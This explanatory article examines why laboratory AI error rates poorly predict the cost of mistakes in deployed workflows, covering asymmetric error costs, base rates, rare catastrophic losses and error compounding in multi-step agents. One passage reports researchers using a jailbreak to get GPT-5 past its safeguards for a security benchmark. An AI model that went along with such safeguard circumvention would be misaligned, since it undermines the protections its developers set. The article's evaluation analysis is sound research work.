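# Why laboratory error rates poorly predict the cost of AI mistakes in deployed workflows

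## What a laboratory error rate measures and what a mistake costs

The laboratory error rate of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the share of test cases it gets wrong under fixed test conditions. Developers usually publish its complement, accuracy, and buyers rely on that figure to decide whether a system is good enough for a job. But the cost of the system's mistakes once people rely on it depends on which mistakes it makes, how often the dangerous cases arise, how a wrong output affects later steps, and whether somebody notices in time. These are features of the deployed workflow, which is the sequence of steps in which people and software use, check and act on an AI output. A test of the system alone leaves most of them out, so two systems with the same error rate can differ greatly in what their mistakes cost.

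### How a benchmark produces an error rate

Laboratory error rates come from benchmarks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a benchmark as a standard suite of curated datasets, specific tasks and predefined success metrics. It serves as a proxy for real-world performance, since nobody can test a system on every input it will receive.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures how often models can fix reported software problems. Its 2,294 tasks were selected from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) in 12 popular Python projects. Each selected change resolved a reported problem and made at least one failing test pass. A model receives the problem report and the codebase and writes a patch, then grading software applies the patch and runs the tests. The score is the percentage of tasks in which every test passes. A patch that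 misspells a variable name and one that would erase customer records each count as one failure if the tests detect them, and any patch that passes counts as a success, whatever else it does to the code.

Where there are no tests to run, experts have to supply the answer key. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had physicians rate 4,249 possible medical actions across 100 cases, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, on a nine-point scale from harmful to necessary. A language model then matched each AI system's free-text advice against those ratings. This automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That is reassuring about the grader, but the disagreement among physicians also makes the answer key somewhat uncertain.

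The NOHARM team graded errors by severity, whereas most benchmarks count every error alike. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average success rate cannot distinguish a harmless formatting slip from a catastrophic action such as deleting files.

A result's external validity is how far it holds outside the conditions in which it was measured. Part of the difficulty in establishing it is statistical. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. When NIST researchers evaluated 22 language models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.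 Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the test, and a hospital or a software team may send the system something different.

A laboratory test can understate or overstate how well an AI agent will perform in use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity tests in which scores kept rising as agents processed more text, up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A test with a lower token limit would therefore understate what the same agent can do in use. The paper also warns that qualities of an output beyond correctness are hard to measure with agent benchmarks, and those qualities matter once the output has to fit into production work. Developers could check a benchmark by comparing its scores with results in use, but *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), an analysis of 28 deployment cases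 in education, healthcare and software engineering, concludes that such validation is rare.

### False alarms and missed cases

When a system sorts cases into real and harmless, its error rate combines false positives, which are harmless cases it flags, with false negatives, which are real cases it misses. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag.

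*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) used 475 real attacks and 319 harmless cases to test an Amazon Web Services agent that investigates security incidents. The agent missed 14 of the attacks and raised false alarms on 85 of the harmless cases, which gives a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 73.4%. (The paper calls the second figure a proxy for precision, but by the usual definitions it is specificity.) The pooled error rate is 12.5%, or 99 errors in 794 cases. About six in seven of those errors are false alarms, so the pooled rate mostly reflects the less harmful mistake.

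Two other terms depend on the mix of cases. The base rate is the share of all cases the system sees that are real, here about 60%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real cases, here 461 of 546, or 84%. Precision falls as real cases become rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity don't change.

Benchmark builders choose the base rate, and their choices vary. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) used 225 attack-related alerts and 1,022 benign ones, a base rate of 18%. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) used one set with 50 real and 50 false alerts and another with 5 real and 30 false. Working security teams face a more lopsided mix than any of these. According to Tsegai and colleagues, analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises.

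### Who acts on the output

In a security operations centre, alert triage means deciding whether to close each alert raised by monitoring software or pass it on for investigation. This is traditionally a junior analyst's job and is now a common target for automation. If a false alarm is passed on, a more senior analyst spends time on it and then closes it. Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may receive no further review, so after a missed attack the intruder keeps their access and can move to other machines or copy data out. Ideally, an AI agent would investigate hardest before closing an alert, but four of the five agent designs that the researchers tested retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before passing one on.

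Clinical decision support is software that advises clinicians on diagnosis, treatment or risk during care. The clinician acts on the advice by ordering a test, writing a prescription or sending the patient home. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) provides guidance on the exclusion. One criterion, as summarized in the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software should enable the clinician to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the clinician need not rely primarily on it. This criterion concerns what the software is for and doesn't address how often clinicians actually find the mistakes. An uncaught error may put a patient on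 the wrong drug, but Wu and colleagues found that more than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as advice that left out a critical test. Omissions are hard to check for because an incomplete answer can look just like a complete one.

A code assistant is an AI system that writes or changes software, from suggested lines to whole tasks. Typically a developer reads the proposed change, runs the tests and merges it into the product. Rabanser and colleagues describe this reviewer as a backstop, and they credit this review for the wide adoption of code assistants despite their imperfect reliability. When an agent works unattended, its output is the final action, and nobody checks it first. An error that gets past review becomes part of the product. It may crash the product at once, in which case the team can often restore the previous version within minutes, or it may be a security hole that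 goes unnoticed while other developers build on it. The same faulty code can therefore do almost no damage or a great deal, depending on when somebody finds it.

### From errors to cost

Three more terms turn these descriptions into arithmetic. The catch rate is the share of AI mistakes that a person or a later check stops before they do harm. An uncaught error is a mistake that passes every check and takes effect. Checking cost is the time and money that people spend verifying outputs, including the correct ones. With error types numbered by i, the expected cost of mistakes and checking is:

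**cost per case = Σᵢ pᵢ × [(1 − cᵢ) × Lᵢ + cᵢ × rᵢ] + v**

Here pᵢ is how often error type i occurs in the deployed mix of cases, cᵢ is its catch rate, Lᵢ is the loss if nobody catches it, rᵢ is the cost of repairing it if somebody does, and v is the checking cost per case. The bracket covers both an error that gets through, which costs Lᵢ, and one that is caught, which costs rᵢ. The checking cost v is outside the sum because the reviewer spends that time whether or not the output is wrong.

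For a system that flags cases, the frequency of missed cases is the base rate × (1 − sensitivity), and the frequency of false alarms is the share of harmless cases × (1 − specificity). A laboratory error rate estimates only the sum of the pᵢ for the benchmark's mix of cases and gives no information about c, L, r or v.

An invented example shows how much about cost an error rate leaves unknown. Two AI assistants each handle 10,000 cases and each err on 200 of them, exactly as their benchmarks predicted. The example excludes repair and checking costs, and the amounts can be in any currency.

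| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors | 200 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 50% |
| Uncaught errors | 20 | 100 |
| Loss per uncaught error | 50 | 5,000 |
| Total loss | 1,000 | 500,000 |

The second assistant's mistakes cost 500 times as much as the first's. The difference in catch rates accounts for a factor of 5, and the difference in loss per error accounts for a factor of 100. The benchmark score measures neither. Halving the second assistant's error rate would save 250,000, but its mistakes would still cost 250 times as much as the first assistant's.

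Researchers have published partial versions of this accounting. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) give each use of a language model a "price of error", the amount its operator would pay to avoid one mistake. They suggest more than $100 for hospital note-taking and perhaps $1 for a shop's search engine. For medical diagnosis, they calculate $333 per error from US malpractice data, using an average payout of about $500,000, one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, a genuine error behind two thirds of lawsuits, and one diagnostic error per 100 diagnoses. This figure covers only payouts, so it leaves out injuries that nobody sues over. It also prices trivial and fatal errors the same and does not include a catch rate.

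In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compared AI output with the work of professionals in 44 occupations. They estimated the cost of having an expert try the model once, review the result and redo the task if it falls short. Review cost $86 per task on average, and doing the task by hand cost $361. OpenAI's GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert on running costs alone, but only 1.18 times cheaper once they added review and redoing, with 39% of its outputs rated better than the expert's. So v and r can cancel nearly all of an apparent saving. The estimate assumes, however, that the reviewer recognises every inadequate output, a catch rate of 100% in the formula. Patwardhan and colleagues also acknowledge that they omit the cost of catastrophic mistakes. When other experts rated the outputs that had lost to a human's, they classed about 3% as catastrophic, meaning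 harmful or dangerously wrong.

The formula gives an average, which can look acceptable even when there is a small chance of a disaster that the organisation could not survive. Rabanser and colleagues measure risk in a similar way, multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity, but for this reason they leave the result out of their overall reliability score.

A better model can also lower p and c together. Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy may make people more likely to accept the remaining errors through automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice against one's own evidence or judgement. Suppose the first assistant's developers halve its errors to 100, but its users trust it more and catch 80% of them instead of 90%. The benchmark score improves, but 20 errors still get through, as many as before.

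## How unequal costs and rare events change what an error rate means

An error rate counts missed cases and false alarms equally, though they seldom do equal harm. A needless biopsy is painful and carries some risk of infection, but a missed cancer can kill. When one kind of mistake does much more harm than another, a condition called asymmetric error costs, the difference affects which decisions are best and therefore which of two systems is better. The base rate matters just as much, because even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when nearly every case is harmless. Statisticians and computer scientists worked out most of this arithmetic well before language models came into use.

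### When a flag is worth raising

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, treated classification as a choice between two actions. Suppose a system estimates the probability p that a case is real, and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the case is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Leaving the case alone is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

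**flag the case when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the threshold for flagging a case is a 50% probability that it is harmful. If a miss costs nine times as much, the threshold drops to 10%, so minimizing the expected cost means flagging many cases that are probably harmless. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, so they implicitly use the 50% threshold whatever the application.

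The right threshold can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, a bank earns 2% of each legitimate purchase it approves and loses the full amount of each fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate customer costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudster is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds about 4%, but a $50 purchase only when it exceeds about 23%. A detector that applied one threshold to both could have a low error rate and still lose the bank money.

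A conventional classifier outputs a probability, and its operator can move the threshold. A language model that gives only a verdict has no threshold to move. Its operator can describe the costs in the prompt instead, but that may not work. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four models the records of 768 patients and asked for a verdict of high or low diabetes risk. They varied the stated cost of a miss from 20 times the cost of a false alarm to one twentieth of it, using three wordings. A higher cost for misses should push verdicts towards "high", and a higher cost for false alarms should push them towards "low". The verdicts shifted in both correct directions and in a consistent order for only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. For most of the others, a larger number in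 the prompt shifted the verdicts the same way whichever mistake it described.

Liu and colleagues could recover each patient's risk from the models' internal activations about as well as conventional classifiers predict it, so the models did not lack information about the patients. The models were from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which are well behind the best current systems, so those systems may not fail in the same way. Still, an operator who relies on such an instruction should check that it shifts decisions in the intended direction.

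### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced in *Decision curve analysis*, uses the same threshold to compare whole systems. It starts from the risk at which a patient would choose treatment. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He implicitly regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1 / (1 + 4) is 20%. This is Elkan's formula read backwards, from the threshold to the costs. The ratio then serves as an exchange rate between false alarms and real cases found:

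**net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t)**

TP is the number of true positives (real cases that the system flags), FP is the number of false positives, n is the total number of cases, and p_t is the threshold probability. Net benefit is measured in true positives per case. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains that a net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as finding 7 real cases in every 100 patients with no false positives.

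If two systems have the same accuracy, either one can make the more costly errors. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 cases, 100 contain the event the systems are meant to detect.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases found | 90 | 60 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 9 and a false alarm 1 | 130 | 370 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 10% | 0.086 | 0.059 |
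| Total cost if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 4 | 170 | 80 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 80% | −0.070 | 0.020 |

System A is much better where misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening, but System B is better where false alarms are expensive, for instance if each one shuts down a production line over a fault that could wait. In that second setting, System A's net benefit is negative, so its owner would do better to flag nothing. Net benefit and cost per case rank the systems the same way in both settings because net benefit is the base rate minus the cost per case, with cost counted in missed cases. At the 10% threshold, System A's cost of 130 equals 14.4 missed cases, or 0.014 per case, so its net benefit is 0.100 − 0.014 = 0.086.

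Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers, and more than half of the papers used it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 measures and rejects accuracy as improper at clinically relevant thresholds other than 50% or the base rate. A measure is improper if a model can score better by reporting the wrong probabilities.

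The system with the lower error rate can be worse than no system. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, consider a condition that is fatal if doctors miss it and easy to treat if they find it early, with a base rate of 20%. One test has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, and the other has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. The more specific test is wrong in 14% of patients and the more sensitive one in 41%. But at a threshold of 5%, where a miss is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the more specific test has a net benefit of 0.098, compared with 0.169 for the more sensitive test and 0.158 for treating every patient without testing. At that threshold, a hospital that relied on the test with the 14% error rate would do more harm than one that treated everybody. The two tests have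 the same net benefit at a threshold of 20%, and the more specific one has the higher net benefit above that.

If one system has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than another, its expected cost is lower whatever each error costs and whatever the base rate. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) proves a version of this for AI agents that must decide whether to change an answer after a user criticises it. A method that abandons fewer correct answers and corrects more wrong ones has a lower expected cost, however often the criticism is mistaken. A gain in balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of case, does not guarantee a lower cost, because one rate may have risen while the other fell.

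### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Precision follows from Bayes' theorem. With b for the base rate:

**precision = b × sensitivity / [b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)]**

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) is tiny too. People tend to overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

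Axelsson then applied the argument to software that looks for intruders in a computer network. He imagined a site with a few dozen workstations and users, a few servers and one security officer who also has other duties. The computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million contain signs of an intrusion, a base rate of 0.002%.

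Even if the software detects every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, only two thirds of its alarms are real. With a detection rate of 70%, which Axelsson considered more realistic, 58% are real. If the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Counting ten records as one event, he estimated about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. The detection rate has little effect on these results. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what an intrusion detector can do, and he doubted that designers could get it as low as one in 100,000 while still detecting at least half of the intrusions.

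The error rate is almost useless in this setting. Software that never raised an alarm would miss every intrusion but be wrong on only 20 records in a million. A detector that caught every intrusion but raised one false alarm per 1,000 records would be wrong on about 1,000 in a million, an error rate about 50 times higher.

Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was an educated guess, since he had few figures on real intrusions. He stated only as a belief that an officer would soon learn to ignore alarms that were mostly false, and he left the question of what alarm quality officers tolerate to future research. His threshold of one in 100,000 also applies to raw audit records. An AI agent that triages alerts receives only what other software has already selected, so its base rate is higher and the requirements are less strict. The same formula still applies, and readers can put in their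 own figures.

The base rate also affects what a system's confidence means. Elkan proved a formula for correcting a probability estimate when the base rate changes. Suppose that half the cases in a test set are real and a well-calibrated system gives one case a 90% probability of being real, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a stream where one case in 1,000 is real, the same evidence gives odds 999 times lower, or 1 to 111, which is a probability of about 0.9%. Flagging that case is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than 111 false alarms. The correction assumes that only the mix has changed, so real and harmless cases each still look as they did in the test set.

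### Ten attacks in 10,000 alerts

SIABench, the security benchmark by Jajodia and colleagues, is a good worked example because it reports results on real and false alerts separately. For its main alert-triage set, the researchers ran two free intrusion detection programs over recorded network traffic from a public dataset, TII-SSRC-23. They labelled an alert real if it matched an attack and false if it matched harmless traffic. An AI agent then examined the traffic behind each alert and judged whether it was real or false.

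OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised 48 of the 50 real attacks (96%) and all 50 false alerts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 attacks and 46 of the 50 false alerts (92%). Both models are now more than a year old, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones. Suppose a security team uses each model on 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks, and that the test rates hold.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
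|---|---|---|
| Error rate in the test | 2% | 4% |
| Expected missed attacks, out of 10 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Expected false alarms, out of 9,990 harmless alerts | 0 | 799 |
| Precision | 100% | 1.2% |
| Error rate on the 10,000 alerts | 0.004% | 8% |

In the test, Claude made twice as many errors as GPT-5, raising four false alarms while GPT-5 missed two attacks. On that mix, GPT-5 is cheaper only if a miss costs less than two false alarms. On the team's alerts, Claude would raise 799 false alarms and miss 0.4 fewer attacks than GPT-5. It would make about 2,000 times as many errors, but it would still be the cheaper choice if a miss costs more than about 2,000 false alarms (799 / 0.4). The break-even point differs from the test's only because the base rate has changed.

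If an analyst costs $60 an hour and needs 20 minutes to dismiss a false alarm, the break-even point is a missed attack that costs $40,000. An attack that infects one laptop may well cost less, and one that stops a company's operations for a week would cost far more. Even with a precision of only 1.2%, Claude removes 92% of the work, because the team has 809 alerts to look at instead of 10,000. But analysts may not examine those 809 carefully when all but 10 are false.

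The samples are too small to support these figures firmly. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on 50 harmless alerts, but a model with a true false-alarm rate of 5.8% would do the same one time in 20. At that rate, GPT-5 would raise about 580 false alarms on the team's alerts instead of none, and the break-even point would fall from 2,000 to about 550. Claude's 4 false alarms in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%, or between 220 and 1,900 false alarms. Claude missed none of the 50 attacks, but its true miss rate could still be nearly 6%. It might therefore miss as many attacks as GPT-5, in which case its extra false alarms would bring no benefit.

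SIABench's other alert set gives a little more evidence about false alarms. GPT-5 recognised all 30 of its false alerts, and Claude recognised 27. Across both sets, GPT-5 correctly judged every false alert that Claude did, plus seven more. If the two models were equally prone to false alarms, all seven disagreements would favour the same model only about one time in 64, so the difference between them is probably real. The other set contains only five real attacks, too few to compare the models on missed attacks. All four models that Jajodia and colleagues tested recognised four of the five, including the small GPT-4o-mini, which got fewer than half of the false alerts right.

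The rates also may not carry over to a working security team. The TII-SSRC-23 dataset contains only six subtypes of harmless traffic, so its 50 false alerts are less varied than a company's, which come from backup jobs, misconfigured printers, software updates and many other sources. GPT-5 also flagged the benchmark's security questions as policy violations, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, to make it complete the tasks. A security team would have to find another way, and might get different results.

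### Rare, very large losses

In practice, the losses from one kind of mistake can differ by factors of thousands, and a few mistakes may account for most of the total. The discussion so far has assumed that every mistake of the same kind causes the same loss. Axelsson acknowledged that his analysis does not distinguish between kinds of intrusion, and SIABench likewise counts every missed attack as one error.

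Suppose an AI system makes a minor mistake in one of every 100 cases and a disastrous mistake in one of every 10,000. Each minor mistake costs 10, and each disastrous one costs 1,000,000. Averaged over all cases, minor mistakes cost 0.1 per case and disastrous ones cost 100. The disastrous mistakes therefore account for 99.9% of the cost, though they are only about 1% of the errors.

Suppose the developers test the system on 500 cases. The test has a 95% chance of containing no disaster. The developers then see about five minor mistakes and estimate the cost at 0.1 per case, which is a thousand times too low. In the other 5% of tests, at least one disaster occurs and the estimate is at least 2,000 per case, or 20 times too high. No test of this size can give an estimate near the true figure of 100. Even with 10,000 cases, more than a third of tests would contain no disaster. To estimate the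 average cost to within about 10%, the developers would need around 100 disasters, which would take about a million cases.

The same 500 cases would give a reasonable estimate of the error rate. A test can measure fairly well how often a system errs yet give almost no information about what the errors cost, because most of the cost comes from rare, expensive mistakes that barely affect the error rate.

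Multiplying the error rate by the average loss can underestimate the cost of mistakes, since mistakes may be more common where the stakes are high. Suppose a bank faces 1,000 fraudulent card payments, 990 of $50 and 10 of $20,000. The average is about $250, so a detector that misses 1% of them should cost the bank about $2,500. The actual loss would be $500 if the ten missed payments were all small, but $200,000 if they were the ten large ones. The larger loss is plausible because criminals who are after large sums have more reason to study the detector.

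Developers can reduce the difficulty by deliberately collecting dangerous cases, say 500 of them, rather than waiting for one to turn up among thousands. They measure how often the system fails on these cases, then multiply that rate by how frequently such cases occur in use to estimate how often the failures will happen. This is much more efficient than random sampling, which is why it is sensible for a test set to contain as many attacks as harmless alerts. But developers have to get that frequency from somewhere other than the benchmark, and the method covers only dangers that somebody has thought of.

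### Putting costs into the benchmark

A defender of benchmarks can reply that a laboratory test can weight errors by their cost. Researchers have started to do this for language models. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,000 questions, half of them answerable and half with false premises or missing information, and gives each its own penalty for a wrong answer. A model earns 1 point for a correct answer or a justified refusal, loses 2 points for refusing an answerable question, and loses the question's assigned penalty for a wrong answer.

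This scoring gives the model a threshold much like Elkan's. If the penalty for a wrong answer is L, the model should answer an answerable question only if its chance of being right is at least (L − 2) / (1 + L). That is 50% when L is 5 and 86% when L is 20, so a well-behaved model would need more confidence to answer a question about drug doses than one about algebra homework.

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models and found that accuracy was a poor guide to the final score, which runs from 0 to 1. Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 each answered about 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.75. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on those questions, 75%, but scored 0.73. Gemini 3.6 Flash had an accuracy of 62% and the highest score, 0.82. Extended reasoning was off in these runs. Turning it on for four models raised their accuracy by 7 to 18 percentage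 points, but their scores changed by only −0.06 to +0.03 because they also answered more questions they should have refused.

A benchmark can take account of costs, and doing so changes the ranking. But the weighted score can predict costs in use only if the people who build and use the benchmark agree on the costs and know the base rates, and if conditions stay stable.

Agreeing on a range of error costs is sometimes enough. The step-by-step guide by Vickers and colleagues describes a hypothetical prediction model for aggressive prostate cancer. Using the model is the best policy whenever the threshold, the risk required for a biopsy, is above 2 or 3%, and the guide's authors consider a threshold above 20% unreasonable. Doctors who disagree about the exact threshold can therefore still agree to use the model. Flores and colleagues developed scores that average a system's performance over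 such a range. A range doesn't settle the SIABench comparison, because the better model changes when a missed attack is counted as equal to about 2,000 false alarms, and one company may put that figure at 100 and another at 100,000.

Costs are also easy to get wrong. Elkan found an incoherent set in a well-known dataset of German loan applicants, where approving a bad customer costs 5, rejecting a good one costs 1, and both correct decisions cost 0. A bank has the same cash after rejecting either kind of customer, so rejecting a good one and rejecting a bad one should have the same cost, not 1 and 0. UtilityBench takes its costs from language models, which were given four questions at a time and picked those where failure would have the most and the least serious consequences. Lei and colleagues compared some of these judgements with human ones. The method can rank questions by seriousness,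 but nobody has measured the actual losses. The benchmark also assigns the same cost to a wrong drug dose whether a nurse or a parent is asking.

Base rates are less of an obstacle when a benchmark reports sensitivity and specificity separately, as SIABench in effect does, because users can then recalculate the results with their own base rate. A single pooled score does not allow this. Half of the questions in UtilityBench call for a refusal, and Gemini 3.6 Flash gained much of its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol by refusing 92% of them, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 62%. A company whose customers rarely ask unanswerable questions would benefit less from that advantage. Finding the local base rate can also be hard. A security team knows how many attacks it has found, but to learn how many there were, it must also look for attacks among the alerts it closed.

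Stable conditions are the hardest requirement to meet. Elkan's correction works only if the cases stay the same and just their mix changes, and Flores and colleagues assume a fixed base rate to isolate the effect of costs. But attackers change their methods once a defence starts to work, and one new detection rule can add thousands of harmless alerts of a kind no test included. The loss from a given mistake also changes, for example when a hospital adds a pharmacist's check after the AI's recommendation or removes one to save money.

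## How errors accumulate over many steps

Most laboratory error rates describe one output or one short task, but a deployed workflow may chain dozens of outputs. A security agent queries a log, interprets the result, queries another log and then closes the alert. A code assistant edits ten files before anyone runs the program. Each step builds on earlier ones, so even a low error rate per step can cause most runs to fail. The share of runs that fail depends on how the errors are related and whether a person or an automated check catches them during the run.

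### Independent steps

The simplest model assumes that every step has the same error rate e, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the run. The chance that all n steps succeed is then:

**P(success) = (1 − e)^n**

A system with a 1% error rate per step completes 82% of 20-step runs, and a system with a 5% error rate completes 36%. The first completes more than twice as many runs, even though their single-step scores of 99% and 95% look similar.

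Now suppose that a person or a program checks each step, catches a share c of the errors, and corrects them before the next step begins. Only e(1 − c) of the steps then go wrong:

**P(success) = (1 − e(1 − c))^n**

If a system has a 5% error rate per step and a check catches 80% of the errors, a 20-step run succeeds 82% of the time. A system with a good check can therefore do as well as an unchecked system that makes a fifth as many errors. The 80% figure is an assumption, and only experiments with human reviewers can show whether people catch that many errors. The operator also has to check the work 20 times per run.

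*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the first formula to give the number of steps a system can complete with a chosen success rate s: ln(s) / ln(1 − e). A system has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and about 693 steps at 99.9%. On a single-step benchmark, that tenfold gain would appear as an increase of 0.9 percentage points.

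To measure such differences, the researchers gave models a list that assigned numbers to common words, then named some of the words and asked for the sum of their numbers. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up to 2,176 numbers in one reply with at least 80% success, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If errors were independent, these results would correspond to error rates of about 0.01% and 0.05% per step. A test of single steps would need tens of thousands of questions to tell the two models apart.

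### Shared causes

When errors share a cause, long runs can succeed more often than they would if errors were independent. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of misreading an invoice's currency, uses that reading at every step, and makes no other mistakes. It completes 95% of its runs correctly, whether they have 2 steps or 200. If each step instead had an independent 5% chance of error, only 36% of 20-step runs would succeed, even though the average share of wrong steps would still be 5%. Operators therefore need more than the per-step error rate to predict how many runs will fail.

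When the errors all come from one misread invoice, rechecking the invoice would let a reviewer correct them all. But a reviewer who starts from the same misreading could inspect all 20 steps and find nothing wrong.

Many causes of failure lie outside the model. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classified 1,196 failures that developers had discussed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The most prominent were failures in carrying out actions and failures in tools, software interfaces and infrastructure, though developers may report these more readily than poor reasoning.

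*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines a public collection of failed runs, including 58 by Magentic-One, a team of agents under an orchestrator. In 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and the run crashed. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of these 25 failures.

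### After the first mistake

An early error can also make later ones more likely. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs on software, computer-use and science tasks. In the software tasks, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In the computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

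With the software figures, about 4.8% of steps go wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 37% of 20-step runs would contain no error. Because the errors cluster, 54% of runs contain no error, and the runs that go wrong contain more errors on average. This clustering does not show that one error causes the next, because pooling easy tasks with tasks that are hard from beginning to end would also produce clusters.

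Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier errors cause later ones. They edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The model became less accurate as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they also got worse as errors increased.

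Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Such reasoning is now standard, so self-conditioning may matter less than it did in 2025. But reasoning does not correct a wrong figure that is already in a spreadsheet. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, problems specific to long tasks accounted for 52% of failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 69% by Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6. The most common of these problems was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong result from an earlier step.

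Agents sometimes recover from their mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use, although the software agents more often failed to notice the mistake through their own reasoning. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback: a failing test exposes a bug that the agent has missed, while an office application may accept a wrong entry without showing an error. The same model can therefore catch a much larger share of its mistakes in a well-tested software project than in an expenses system.

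Without such feedback, detection is slow. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested six models on workflows that span several desktop applications. Depending on the model, they noticed an error without prompting in 20 to 38% of cases, after an average delay of 9 to 42 steps. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B later repaired about 19% of its wrong steps. Even if every repair came before the next step, that rate would raise success in the 5% example only from 36% to 44%.

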